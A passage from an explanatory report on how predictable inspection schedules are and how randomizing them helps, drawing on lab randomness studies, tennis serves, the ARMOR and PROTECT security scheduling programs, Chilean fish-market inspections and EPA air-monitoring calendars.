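Wong and colleagues measured randomness by compressibility. A compression program shortens a sequence by replacing repeated strings with shorter codes, so a random sequence shrinks less than a patterned one. They divided the compressed length of each student's sequence by the average for computer-generated random sequences of the same length. A score of 1 means that a sequence is as hard to compress as the average computer-generated one, and 95% of individual computer-generated sequences scored between 0.973 and 1.027. Both groups facing the pattern-seeking computer had average scores within this range during the game but below it before and after.

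The warning made no detectable difference to the scores, but the researchers had excluded students with outlying sequences. They excluded 10 of the 61 students who got no warning but only 2 of the 50 who got one. If most of the outlying sequences were unusually repetitive, the warning may have helped the worst randomizers, and the exclusions would have hidden that benefit.

The improvement disappeared almost as soon as the game ended, and scores afterwards were not significantly higher than before it. Students still avoided repeats less than they had at the start, so their runs of the same choice stayed longer, but other patterns evidently came back. Students also couldn't tell how well they were doing. Those who thought their last sequence was more random than their first had not improved more than the others.

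It is unclear which feature of the game helped, because the students got an opponent and feedback together and nobody has yet tested the two separately in this design. Money was not the reason, since the students received the same course credit whether they won or lost. Larger stakes might have produced a larger improvement, or one that lasted.

### What a compressibility test can miss

Students whose sequences were about as hard to compress as computer-generated ones lost 11 or 12 more rounds in every hundred than they won against the pattern-seeking computer, although the compression results suggested an even game. Only 7 of the 99 students beat the computer, whereas someone playing at random would have done so roughly 40% of the time, even allowing for the point it received whenever a player missed a round.

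One reason is that a small bias helps an opponent more than it helps a compression program. Suppose a player repeats his last choice 25% of the time instead of 33%, and picks each of the others 37.5% of the time. After rock, his opponent should play scissors, which wins 37.5% of the time, ties 37.5% and loses 25%. The opponent then wins 12.5 more rounds per hundred than he loses, about the margin by which the students lost. But the entropy of each choice, a measure of its information, falls only from 1.585 bits to 1.561. Even a perfect compression program would therefore shorten the record of the player's choices by just 1.5%, which would leave his score well inside the range that Wong and colleagues counted as random.

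Their comparison was also lenient. They checked whether a group's average score fell within the range for single random sequences, but averages vary much less than single scores. The average for 50 random sequences would nearly always lie within 0.004 of 1. A group average of 0.98 would pass their test and still be clearly worse than the computer's.

Compressibility also measures only the sequence itself. If a player always copies his opponent's last move and the opponent plays at random, the copied sequence is random too and no compression program could shorten it, but the opponent knows every move in advance. Wong and colleagues' computer used the outcomes of earlier rounds as well as the choices, so it could exploit reactions to winning and losing that the compression score doesn't measure. They suggest that players perhaps can't help trying to outguess the computer, even after learning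 that they would do better to be unpredictable. Competition might then reduce the usual avoidance of repeats but add a new habit of reacting to the opponent.

A reviewer can also be predictable even when her schedule looks random. If she checks an employee the day after every customer complaint, and complaints arrive at random, the dates in her log will look random too, but an employee who hears about the complaints will know when she is coming.

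### Tennis servers and penalty takers

Students playing for points may not care enough, so economists have studied professional athletes, who practise for years and lose money when an opponent predicts their play. A tennis player makes about 100 serves in a match and can aim each one wide, at the returner's body or down the middle. The returner has less than half a second to react to a first serve, so guessing its direction correctly is valuable.

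If servers and returners play their equilibrium mixed strategies, every direction the server uses should win the point equally often. Otherwise he would gain by using the better direction more. The direction of each serve should also be independent of earlier ones, or the returner could anticipate it. Only independence directly concerns predictability, since a server with a predictable pattern can still have equal success rates if no returner has noticed it.

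Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, examined ten matches and found that minimax theory largely explained players' choice of serve direction, except that they switched too often. Zhu and Naikar (2026), in their review in *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning*, report that later findings on both points are mixed. Hsu and colleagues (2007) found no significant dependence between serves in a broader set of matches, while Spiliopoulos (2016) found that the degree of dependence on earlier serves varied among top men. Gauriot and colleagues (2020) supported Walker and Wooders with data from over 3,000 matches. Anderson and colleagues (2021) rejected the prediction that serves in all directions win equally often.

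Zhu and Naikar trained models to predict serve direction, using 70% of each player's recorded first serves. The models' inputs were the server's earlier choices and success rates, an estimate of how far each player had run, and an index of how anxious the state of the match was likely to make them. On the remaining serves, the models predicted the right direction about 49% of the time for men and 44% for women, compared with 33% for random guessing among three directions.

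These figures do not show that servers fail to randomize. Roger Federer seldom serves at the body, so anyone who always guessed his favourite direction would be right far more than a third of the time, and that lopsided mix may well be his best. Zhu and Naikar don't report how well that simple guess would do. The running counts of serves in each direction were among the most useful inputs, so much of the models' success may come from each player's preference for certain directions. Accuracy also varied widely. The models correctly predicted 36% of Angelique Kerber's serves from one side of the court and 58% from the other.

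The most favourable evidence that people can randomize against an opponent comes from football. In *Professionals Play Minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) analysed 1,417 penalty kicks and found that kickers scored about equally often on either side and that their choices were independent of earlier ones. In 2008, he and Volij reported that footballers also played close to equilibrium in laboratory games. In a reply, *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) tested professional poker players, bridge players, American professional soccer players and students, and found that none of the groups came close to equilibrium play. They concluded that the professionals most likely couldn't transfer their skill to an unfamiliar setting, which fits Wong and colleagues' finding that students lost their improvement when the game ended. People who randomize well in their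 own game might therefore do no better than anyone else at randomizing an audit schedule.

### Reviewers rarely learn that someone predicted them

A tennis server knows within seconds whether the returner guessed right, but a reviewer usually never finds out whether an employee guessed her schedule, because misconduct on a day she didn't check leaves nothing in her records. An employee who offends only when a check is unlikely makes misconduct look rarer than it is. The better he predicts her checks, the less misconduct she finds, which may reassure her and encourage her to keep choosing days the same way.

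The students in Wong and colleagues' study made 200 choices against an opponent in a single session, whereas a reviewer who decides once each working day needs 40 weeks to make as many. The employee has to wait just as long for that much evidence, and people don't use such evidence very efficiently. Most of the students facing the cycling computer beat it without any hint, but they gained only 40 points on average, while someone who knew the cycle from the start could have expected about 170. An ordinary employee may therefore miss much of what a program like Pearce's would find in the same log.

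A manager could supply some of the missing feedback by running such a program on the reviewer's log and showing her how often its predictions were right. Wong and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which people would see a running score of their randomness but have no opponent. The experiment would test whether feedback alone is enough, and whether its effect lasts after the score is removed.

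## Police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport

Airport police may face an opponent who studies their schedule, and they get no more feedback than a reviewer does. James Butts, then head of law enforcement for the Los Angeles airports, said terrorists can spend 18 to 36 months watching a target for patterns, according to Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random*. In August 2007 his officers started using a computer program to choose where to stop cars on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport (LAX), and in November they began using it for dog patrols in the terminals. Researchers at the University of Southern California built the program, called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes).

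### How officers chose before ARMOR

Accounts of the earlier checkpoints differ in detail. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that officers ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it from road to road in a fixed, repeating sequence. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes a cycle with random changes, in which no checkpoint appeared on two consecutive days. According to *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues), the police described alternating checkpoints, so that one active today would be inactive tomorrow. None of these accounts covers the earlier dog patrols.

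In all three versions, a road that had a checkpoint one day was clear the next. Suppose the police choose one of five roads at random each day but never pick the same road twice in a row. An attacker who sees today's checkpoint can take that road tomorrow and be certain to avoid the checkpoint. If each day's draw were independent, his chance would be 80%. If the sequence is fixed, he can also plan weeks ahead.

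The direct evidence of patterns at LAX is thin. Jain and colleagues mention a study of the old schedules but don't say how many days it covered or how large the random changes were. They cite laboratory work, including Wagenaar's, for the broader point that people randomize badly. Because a fixed sequence is a routine rather than a failed attempt at randomness, the LAX case shows how predictable a convenient routine can be but is little evidence of how well officers randomize when they try.

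Officers may also have followed a pattern in choosing cars. ARMOR took away much of their discretion over which cars to search, and airport employees were then searched more often, which Butts told Route Fifty they weren't used to. If officers had been waving colleagues through, an attacker with an airport job would have been less likely to be searched.

Better data come from Boston, where An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, counted US Coast Guard patrols in the port before and after a successor to ARMOR began scheduling them. Under the old schedules, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and the more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. The weekly peak may have come from staffing rather than from a scheduler's attempt to be random, but an observer could have exploited it either way.

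### From targets to a drawn schedule

ARMOR's designers assumed that the attacker watches the police before acting. The police commit to a mixed strategy, and the attacker learns the probabilities but not the result of the day's draw. He then attacks wherever he expects to gain most. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, and Avenhaus and colleagues call the same kind of commitment leadership.

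The program first needs a list of targets, with inbound roads as the targets for checkpoints and terminals as the targets for dogs. It also needs four payoffs for each target, covering what the police and the attacker each gain or lose from an attack when the target is guarded and when it is not. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the attacker gains 30 and the police lose 20 if the target is unguarded, while the attacker loses 10 and the police gain 5 if it is guarded. The deterrence threshold g/(g + L) is then 75%, so an attack is worthwhile only if the police guard the target less than 75% of the time.

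At LAX, experts supplied formulas that turned passenger numbers, likely damage and other conditions into payoffs. Heavy traffic also affected the payoffs, because it makes a dangerous car harder to catch. The attacker's gain did not have to equal the police's loss, since even a captured attacker might value the publicity.

The police also don't know who the attacker is. ARMOR therefore allows several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability, such as a 20% chance of a well-financed terrorist and an 80% chance of an amateur. Each type picks the target that is best for him given the police's probabilities. The program searches for the probabilities that give the police the highest average payoff given these choices. The biggest dog-patrol game had 784 possible deployments. ARMOR solved such games with four attacker types within 80 seconds, while an older method could not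 finish in 20 minutes with more than two types.

Finally, the program draws a schedule. Pita and colleagues give the example of placing two checkpoints on three roads, where A and B are valuable and C is not. ARMOR might give a 70% chance to the pair A and B, and a 15% chance to each of the other two pairs. It draws one pair at random and displays it in a spreadsheet. Over many draws, A and B each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C has one 30% of the time.

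Committing first can itself be an advantage. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, illustrates this with a small game whose table lists the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both sides move at once, the leader plays a, which gives the leader more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to choosing between a and b by tossing a coin, the follower expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d. He therefore plays d, and the leader averages 3.5. This works only if the follower knows about the commitment. The press coverage of ARMOR therefore did no harm, and Taylor and colleagues report that experts thought its visibility helped to deter attacks.

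### Why an even draw is not the best draw

Suppose one dog team guards two terminals. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at the large terminal and 1 at the small one, and he gains nothing if he meets the team. If the team is at the large terminal with probability c, his expected gain from attacking there is 3(1 − c). The small terminal is unguarded with probability c, so his expected gain from attacking it is c.

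If the team splits its time evenly, the attacker expects to gain 1.5 at the large terminal and 0.5 at the small one, so he attacks the large one. Moving the team there more often lowers his best expected gain until the two terminals are equal, when 3(1 − c) = c. That happens when the team spends three-quarters of its time at the large terminal (c = 3/4), and he then expects 0.75 from either one. If the team were there any more often, the small terminal would be the better target. An even split is just as unpredictable from day to day, but it doubles the attacker's expected gain.

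In this case the best probabilities are proportional to the terminals' values, but that rule fails with three terminals worth 3, 2 and 1.

| Rule for one team | Chance of guarding each terminal (3, 2, 1) | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Even draw | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.0 |
| In proportion to value | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1.5 |
| Best commitment | 3/5, 2/5, 0 | 1.2 |

The best plan never guards the smallest terminal. This predictability does no harm, because an attacker who is certain to succeed there would still gain only 1, less than the 1.2 he expects at either of the others. Any time the team spent there would make one of the larger terminals easier to attack.

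### When officers change the draw

ARMOR let officers force a checkpoint at a given time and place, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. Officers sometimes had good reasons to intervene, such as intelligence about a particular road, but each intervention changes the probabilities. If an officer forbids road C in the three-road example, ARMOR always picks A and B, and C never has a checkpoint. The program displays a warning when someone forces an unlikely combination or forbids a likely one, but the officer makes the final decision. Pita and colleagues caution that frequent overrides can completely alter the mixed strategy.

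Overrides can also bring back alternation bias. Suppose a supervisor in the two-terminal example uses the best probabilities but never sends the dog team to the small terminal two days in a row. An attacker who sees the team there one day knows the terminal will be unguarded the next, and can attack it then to gain 1 instead of 0.75. If the supervisor forbids repeats at both terminals, the team alternates. An attacker who sees it at the large terminal today can attack there tomorrow and gain 3, four times what he could expect under the original probabilities.

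According to Taylor and colleagues and Jain and colleagues, LAX officers chose not to modify the schedules. They still judged the results by eye. Security Management's *Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* reports that during the trial, police and developers noticed that one road had a checkpoint only 5% of the time in a given week, while another had one 25% of the time. Butts said tweaking the software fixed the problem.

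The uneven coverage may not have been a problem. Pita and colleagues report almost the same pair of figures for a single checkpoint, 4.76% in one week and 23.8% in another, and treat the difference as ordinary variation. These percentages match one and five placements out of 21. If that checkpoint had a one-in-seven chance at each placement, about one week in six would have one placement or fewer, and about one in six would have five or more. The schedule was also designed to cover some roads more than others over the long run. Evening out coverage would have made the schedule look more random to its users but weakened it.

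Coast Guard users in Boston had similar complaints. They complained that the program kept repeating a patrol area, which it did because that area was about ten times as valuable as the ones it rarely chose. They also complained that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. With 60 patrols and 24 equally likely starting hours, about two hours should go unused on average. An and colleagues had to prepare a plain-language briefing on probability and sampling to answer such questions.

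ARMOR's first dog schedules were very detailed, and officers disliked them, so the designers switched to looser ones that let officers respond to events. This helped officers accept the program, but a handler could still fall into a habit within the looser schedule.

### How well ARMOR performed

Much of the evidence comes from simulations based on ARMOR's own payoffs. In four games, Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's dog patrols with patrols chosen uniformly at random, assuming that the attacker always chooses his best response.

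| Method | Dog teams | Average reward to police |
|---|---|---|
| Even draw | 6 | −1.47 |
| ARMOR | 3 | 1.11 |
| ARMOR | 5 | 3.38 |
| ARMOR | 6 | 4.41 |

In the simulation, three teams on ARMOR's schedule scored better than six placed evenly. With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR was certain to score at least as well, because it calculates the best schedule for the same payoffs that the simulation uses to score it. The simulation is useful for estimating the size of ARMOR's advantage, but the estimate is only as reliable as the payoffs.

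Another simulation tested the effect of predictability. The police placed one checkpoint on one of five roads, and the attacker watched for up to 100 days and used simple pattern recognition before attacking. ARMOR did better than both a strict cycle and a random draw that never used the same road twice in a row. However, it also weighted the roads by value, which neither of the other schedules did. The simulation had no schedule that chose roads independently and with equal probability, so we can't tell how much of ARMOR's advantage came from avoiding these patterns and how much came from weighting by value.

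The designers also tested ARMOR's schedules on people in pirates-and-treasure games. Participants chose a target after receiving information about the payoffs and the guards' strategy, and they earned more for playing well. Taylor and colleagues report that ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules that gave every target equal probability, whether participants knew the guards' probabilities perfectly, partly or not at all. These experiments show that weighting targets by value helps against imperfect human attackers. They didn't include handmade schedules, so they don't measure what police gain by replacing a human scheduler.

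At the airport itself, officers found 30 drug offences at checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. But by 2008 a larger security budget also let the police run several checkpoints instead of one, which would find more drugs on any schedule. They had also started moving the checkpoints during the day. The drivers they caught may not have been studying the schedule, and better deterrence should eventually leave fewer offences to find.

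Senior officers praised the program. Erroll Southers, an assistant chief of the airport police, told a congressional hearing that LAX had become safer, partly because of ARMOR. He was also associate director of the university research centre that had funded ARMOR's development, so he had an interest in its success.

### Air marshals and Boston harbour

The Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed officers on some US airlines' flights. In 2006, a federally funded research centre recommended that the service choose those flights more randomly, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In October 2009, the service began limited use of IRIS, a program based on the same ideas as ARMOR. IRIS calculates the value of each flight from its attributes, so in one test officers had to enter only 114 values instead of 10,284.

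Jain and colleagues tested IRIS on a week of real flights with made-up payoffs. In the largest case, with 2,571 flights, drawing uniformly at random gave a payoff 19% lower than IRIS did. The Federal Air Marshal Service also ran its own evaluation of the program but disclosed no details.

GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) later criticized how the service divides its marshals between domestic and international flights before it randomly selects flights. The service based this division on its travel budget and staff numbers, without considering risk. When it revised its domestic strategy in 2014, it relied on experts' judgment rather than a risk assessment. Good randomization within each group of flights cannot correct a poor division of marshals between the groups.

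The Coast Guard began using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011. The program chooses which areas a boat visits, what the crew does in each and when the patrol starts. Unlike ARMOR, it allows for mistakes by attackers. The probability that an attacker picks a target is proportional to exp(λ × expected gain), where λ measures how reliably he picks the better option. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and at very high values he always picks the best target. An and colleagues set λ to 1.5 after consulting Coast Guard experts about the plausible range. In the two-terminal example with an even split, this attacker would choose the large terminal 82% of the time.

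After the Coast Guard introduced PROTECT, the weekly dip in patrols disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. These are real before-and-after data, but the published charts omit the actual counts, and the Coast Guard had also redrawn the patrol areas. Even coverage across the week also doesn't show that each day's route was independent of the last, because a crew could visit every area equally often on each weekday and still never repeat the previous day's route.

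A Coast Guard team that plays attackers judged that deterrence had improved, but An and colleagues give no scores. Crews reported more illicit activity than before, with no increase in resources. They had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the schedule was not the only change.

### Guessed payoffs and missing attacks

The payoffs are estimates, since nobody can ask terrorists what they value. Pita and colleagues promise the best use of police resources only if those estimates are accurate. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that errors in them can change the best schedule a great deal. As a check, they made the police's losses from successful attacks four times as large. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check tested only one kind of error and did not vary the attacker's preferences.

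The two-terminal example shows how much a bad guess matters. If the police think the large terminal is worth 2 instead of 3, they guard it two-thirds of the time. The attacker then expects 1 instead of 0.75, still much less than the 1.5 he would expect under an even draw. If the police swap the two values, they guard the large terminal only a quarter of the time, and he expects 2.25. With terminals worth 3 and 1, weighting is worse than an even draw only if the police are wrong about which terminal the attacker values more. When the true values are closer, exaggerating the difference can also make weighting worse than an even draw. If the terminals are worth 3 and 2 but the police think the large one is worth nine times as much as the small one, they guard the large one 90% of the time. The attacker then expects 1.8 at the small one, compared with 1.5 under an even draw.

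Critics can also object that real attackers don't calculate expected gains. The designers' main replies are the pirate games, which were played by volunteers, and PROTECT's model, which assumes that attackers make mistakes. In simulations, PROTECT's schedule did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker over most of the plausible range of λ, and its advantage grew when crews' actual coverage strayed from the plan. Both replies have limits, because the volunteers were not terrorists and the simulated attackers made the kind of mistakes that the model assumes.

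The lack of attacks is harder to overcome. Taylor and colleagues explain that nobody can count the attacks a schedule deterred, and that switching the system on and off to compare results would be impractical and possibly unethical. Live mock attacks could endanger participants. *Security Applications* (2009), an article from the same research programme, makes a similar point about controlled experiments and adds that laboratory tests leave out features of the real problem. The designers therefore combine several imperfect kinds of evidence. Together these make a good case for weighting by value, but they give no estimate of how many attacks the old patterns would have allowed.

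### Whether the programs are still in use

The public record is clearest for the programs' first few years. ARMOR had been running at LAX for more than two years when Jain and colleagues wrote in 2010. PROTECT spread from Boston to New York in early 2012 and then to the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. According to an undated U.S. Coast Guard page, Boston "continues using" the program. The page's wording closely matches the Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012), so it probably dates from about the same time. It does not establish that PROTECT is still in use in 2026.

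## Inspections on a known timetable: fish markets in Chile and air monitors in the United States

Researchers have studied what people do when no inspector is due by sending shoppers to try to buy illegal fish and by using satellites to measure smoke over towns. This behavior is easier to measure than the effect of airport patrols, because nobody can count the attacks that patrols deter.

### The September hake ban

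Chile bans the catch and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. The ban is hard to enforce at sea because small crews fish at night from hundreds of scattered villages. In 2015 the national fish service, Sernapesca, focused instead on inspecting the outdoor markets where most people buy hake. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized trial of these inspections.

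Fish vendors move between neighbourhoods on a fixed weekly schedule, for example selling at one market on Wednesdays and Sundays and at another on Tuesdays and Fridays. A group of vendors that travels together is called a circuit. The trial covered 106 circuits in Chile's five central regions, outside the capital. The researchers chose 83 at random for inspections and planned none for the other 23.

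Of the 83 circuits, 39 had a predictable visit schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m. For the other 44, the research team varied the day at random from week to week but kept the number of visits the same. The team also planned two visits a week for 34 of the 83 circuits and one for the other 49. A vendor caught with fresh hake lost the fish and paid a US$200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

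To measure sales, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers, most of them women aged 40 to 50, like the markets' usual customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls during the ban and asked for hake even when none was on display. They didn't know which markets Sernapesca was inspecting, and the inspectors didn't know there was a study.

Hake became harder to buy everywhere that month. The share of stalls selling it fell by 36 percentage points even in the control group, which had no planned inspections and excluded circuits where a separate campaign urged people in most neighbourhoods not to buy hake. The table shows the additional fall in the inspected circuits.

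| Planned inspections | Circuits | Additional fall in availability (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable days | 39 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable days | 44 | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| Two visits a week | 34 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| One visit a week | 49 | 16.2 | 9.0 |

Only unpredictable visits had a detectable effect, and the 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from about 1 point to 38. The evidence is firmer for the 13-point difference between the two schedules (p = 0.036). If the schedules worked equally well, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. The estimated effects of both schedules depend on the same control group, which had fewer than 23 circuits, so the uncertainty about that group largely cancels out when the schedules are compared with each other.

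The difference also remains under two other analyses. Some vendors closed their stalls during the ban, and counting those stalls as not selling hake gives falls of 6.1 and 19.7 points. Some inspected circuits were also part of the consumer campaign, and defining that campaign's reach more narrowly gives falls of 3.6 and 16.9 points.

Because the research team set the unpredictable days, the trial compares a timetable with a random draw. No group of inspectors chose the days by intuition, so the trial can't show how much of the 13 points an inspector with the usual alternation bias would lose. Inspectors did choose which of a circuit's markets to visit, partly for convenience.

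### Visits that never happened

Sernapesca's logs show far fewer visits than the plan called for, although inspectors may have failed to record some. About three in ten of the 83 circuits had no recorded visit. Circuits due one predictable visit a week averaged 1.3 visits over the month.

This makes it harder to believe that vendors worked out the timetable. A vendor who has seen one inspection, on a Tuesday, has little reason to expect the next one on a Tuesday. But vendors may have told each other what they saw, or already known Sernapesca's routines. The predictable circuits also received slightly fewer visits, an average of 2.4 compared with 2.7, which might explain a little of the difference.

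Some direct evidence suggests that vendors adapted to the schedule. In the second half of the month, their sales shifted towards the markets and weekdays in their circuit that inspectors had not visited. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak treat this as only suggestive, because inspectors chose which markets to visit and might have picked ones that were already different.

### What vendors learned besides the timetable

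Vendors also learned how to pass inspections. Some kept hake in a cooler behind their price boards and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were lenient about it. Many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh.

After inspections began, 7.2% of vendors in the inspected circuits sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. The shoppers found neither practice in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected circuit. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometres, about 4% of vendors did one or the other, so the tricks may have spread by word of mouth. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or "freezing" it.

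These tricks make inspections look more effective than they are. In circuits with inspections but no consumer campaign, sales of fresh hake on open display fell by 17.8 points more than in the control group. Sales of hake in any form fell by 13.0 points more, a difference that is not statistically significant. Inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found. Part of that gap may come from vendors who obeyed the law on days they expected a visit, and the rest from illegal hake that inspectors missed or excused.

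### Why more visits can do worse

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain these results with a model in which vendors learn from each visit. A vendor learns that inspections are more common than she thought, which discourages her from selling, but she also learns what inspectors overlook, which encourages her.

Let v be the vendor's gain from selling hake, F the fine and q the chance of a visit as she judges it. Hiding the fish costs her c and saves her from the fine with probability h if an inspector comes. Her expected payoffs are:

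selling openly = v − qF

selling hidden fish = v − q(1 − h)F − c

She stops selling when both are negative. If hiding isn't possible, this condition is the deterrence condition from the start of the report, with F in place of g + L.

In the researchers' simulations, the average gain is 1, the fine is 18, hiding costs 0.1, and h rises with each visit towards a limit of 0.7. A vendor with an average gain who sells openly stops once she thinks the chance of a visit is above 1/18, or 5.6%. If she hides her sales and h has reached its limit, she stops only once she thinks the chance is above 0.9/(0.3 × 18), or 16.7%. To make her stop, Sernapesca would then have to convince her that inspections are three times as frequent.

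Whether more frequent visits help depends on which lesson she learns faster. Suppose a vendor with a gain of 1.2 at first expects a visit on 5% of days. After t days and Y visits, she estimates the chance of a visit as (2 + Y)/(40 + t). The table shows her position after 16 days at the simulations' high and low visit frequencies.

| | Visits on 50% of days | Visits on 30% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Visits so far | 8 | 5 |
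| Chance of a visit, as she judges it | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| Chance that hiding works | 69% | 8% |
| Highest chance of a visit at which selling pays | 19.5% | 6.7% |
| Her decision | Sells hidden hake | Does not sell |

In the model, a vendor who gets more visits sells even though she thinks another visit is more likely, because she has learned to hide her fish. Her advantage is temporary, since a vendor who gets fewer visits eventually learns to hide fish as well as she does. In the long run, more frequent visits are a stronger deterrent.

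The trial's results are consistent with the model but are weak evidence for it. One visit a week reduced availability by 9.2 points more than two did, with a p-value of 0.28. The data are compatible with two visits being anywhere from about 7 points better to 26 points worse than one. The two groups also started out alike and diverged later in the month, as the model predicts, but the researchers had not specified their tests of learning in advance. The trial does show that extra visits brought no detectable benefit, although the high-frequency circuits received about three times as many (4.1 on average, compared with 1.4).

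The model also implies that spreading visits unpredictably is a mistake when there are too few of them. Suppose vendors alternate between two markets and stop selling only where the chance of a visit exceeds 16.7%. If each market has 100 market days and an inspector can make 40 visits in total, she can give each market a 20% chance of a visit, which deters sales in both. With only 25 visits, each market would have a 12.5% chance and vendors would keep selling in both, so she should put all 25 into one market, where a 25% chance would deter sales. Lazear uses the same reasoning to argue for announcing some audits.

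Unpredictable visits cost Sernapesca about 10% more than predictable ones, because inspectors had to be on call for longer. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimate that they still cost much less per hake saved, at $4.51 compared with $13.11. The consumer campaign cost $4.98 per hake saved and involved no inspections for vendors to evade. The Chilean government chose to expand the campaign.

### The one-day-in-six calendar

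Vendors in Chile had to discover the inspectors' timetable, but the United States government published its timetable for monitoring air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of fine particles in outdoor air. Many monitors collect the particles on a filter, which a technician must fetch and a laboratory must weigh. To save money, the EPA lets some sites run their monitors only every third or sixth day, on dates set by a national calendar.

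A six-day cycle falls on each day of the week once every 42 days, so it gives a representative sample as long as nobody responds to the schedule. But the schedule is completely predictable, so a factory that wants to burn more on unmonitored days can plan a year ahead.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, looked for such a response using a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning. Its instruments estimate the amount of particles in the air from how much sunlight the particles scatter and absorb. Zou compared readings on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013, in the 10-kilometre squares around 1,193 sites where monitors ran one day in six.

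Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored days, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. This difference is about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Levels were about the same on all five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth, when monitoring took place.

The resulting error in a site's average is slightly smaller, because the average should include the monitored days too. If pollution is 100 on the monitored day and 101.6 on each of the other five days, the true average is 101.3 and the monitor understates it by about 1.3%. This assumes that particle levels near the ground change in proportion to the satellite reading, which covers the whole column of air.

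### Where the gap is largest

A 1.3% error matters little where the air is clean, but the gap exceeded 7% when a county's average in the previous month was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. With a 7% gap, a monitor would read 15 when the true average was about 15.9. Counties that break the limit face stricter factory permits and can lose federal highway money, so the gap was largest where the incentive was strongest. Zou found almost no gap when a county's air had recently been good.

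The counties with the largest gaps clustered in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest. They were more likely to have many jobs in wood products or mining. Wood-products plants run at only about 60% of capacity, so they can easily move production between days. Coal power plants, by contrast, often run around the clock, and changing their output for a single day would be expensive.

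Local governments may have contributed to the gap. When they expect bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to start a warning on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, but it suggests that some officials considered the monitoring schedule. He has no comparable records of what individual factories did, so he can only infer their role.

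### Could something else explain it?

Weather is an unlikely cause, since it should not vary with the EPA's six-day cycle, and controlling for weather and the day of the week left the estimate unchanged. Zou also found no gap around sites that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured toxic pollutants on the six-day calendar without any legal limit to enforce. Nobody had a reason to respond to the calendar in either case.

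His best test uses 490 monitoring sites that closed. Before they closed, the gap around them was 2.1%. Afterwards it was −0.1%, although the national calendar still applied elsewhere. Pollution rose on the days when the monitors would have run and changed little on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitoring days without raising them on other days to compensate.

The EPA Office of Inspector General later found a different pattern in its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covers 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020.

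| Type of site | Zou, 2001–2013 | Inspector general, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% higher when off | Inconclusive |
| One day in three | 0.3% higher, not significant | About 9% higher when off |
| Every day | No gap | About 4% higher when off |

"Off" days are defined differently in the bottom row. Zou used the dates of the six-day calendar, while the inspector general's staff used days when a daily monitor was out of service. Nobody could have planned around those days using a published calendar, so the 4% gap suggests a rival explanation, that the agencies running the monitors switch them off when they expect bad air. An earlier EPA analysis found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were off more often on high-pollution days than on other days. Some of those outages could be innocent, for example if smoke or heat makes equipment fail.

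The methods also differed, because the EPA Office of Inspector General used modelled pollution levels that combined satellite data with weather and readings from ground monitors. Since the model uses those readings, it may make different errors on days when the local monitor is off. The office warns that its results don't show malicious behaviour at any particular site.

When its staff examined sites one by one, 151 of 423 intermittent sites had significantly worse air when their monitors were off, compared with 22 of 609 daily sites. Other sites had cleaner air at those times, so a national average can hide a serious problem at a few places. At one intermittent site in California, the difference was 13.5 micrograms per cubic metre, more than the current annual limit of 9.

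A polluter may not need to know a monitor's schedule if it receives frequent air-quality readings, which could help it evade even a monitor that never switches off. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings every five minutes, and a national news organization alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions and reduce what a nearby monitor recorded.

### Whether the calendar still applies in 2026

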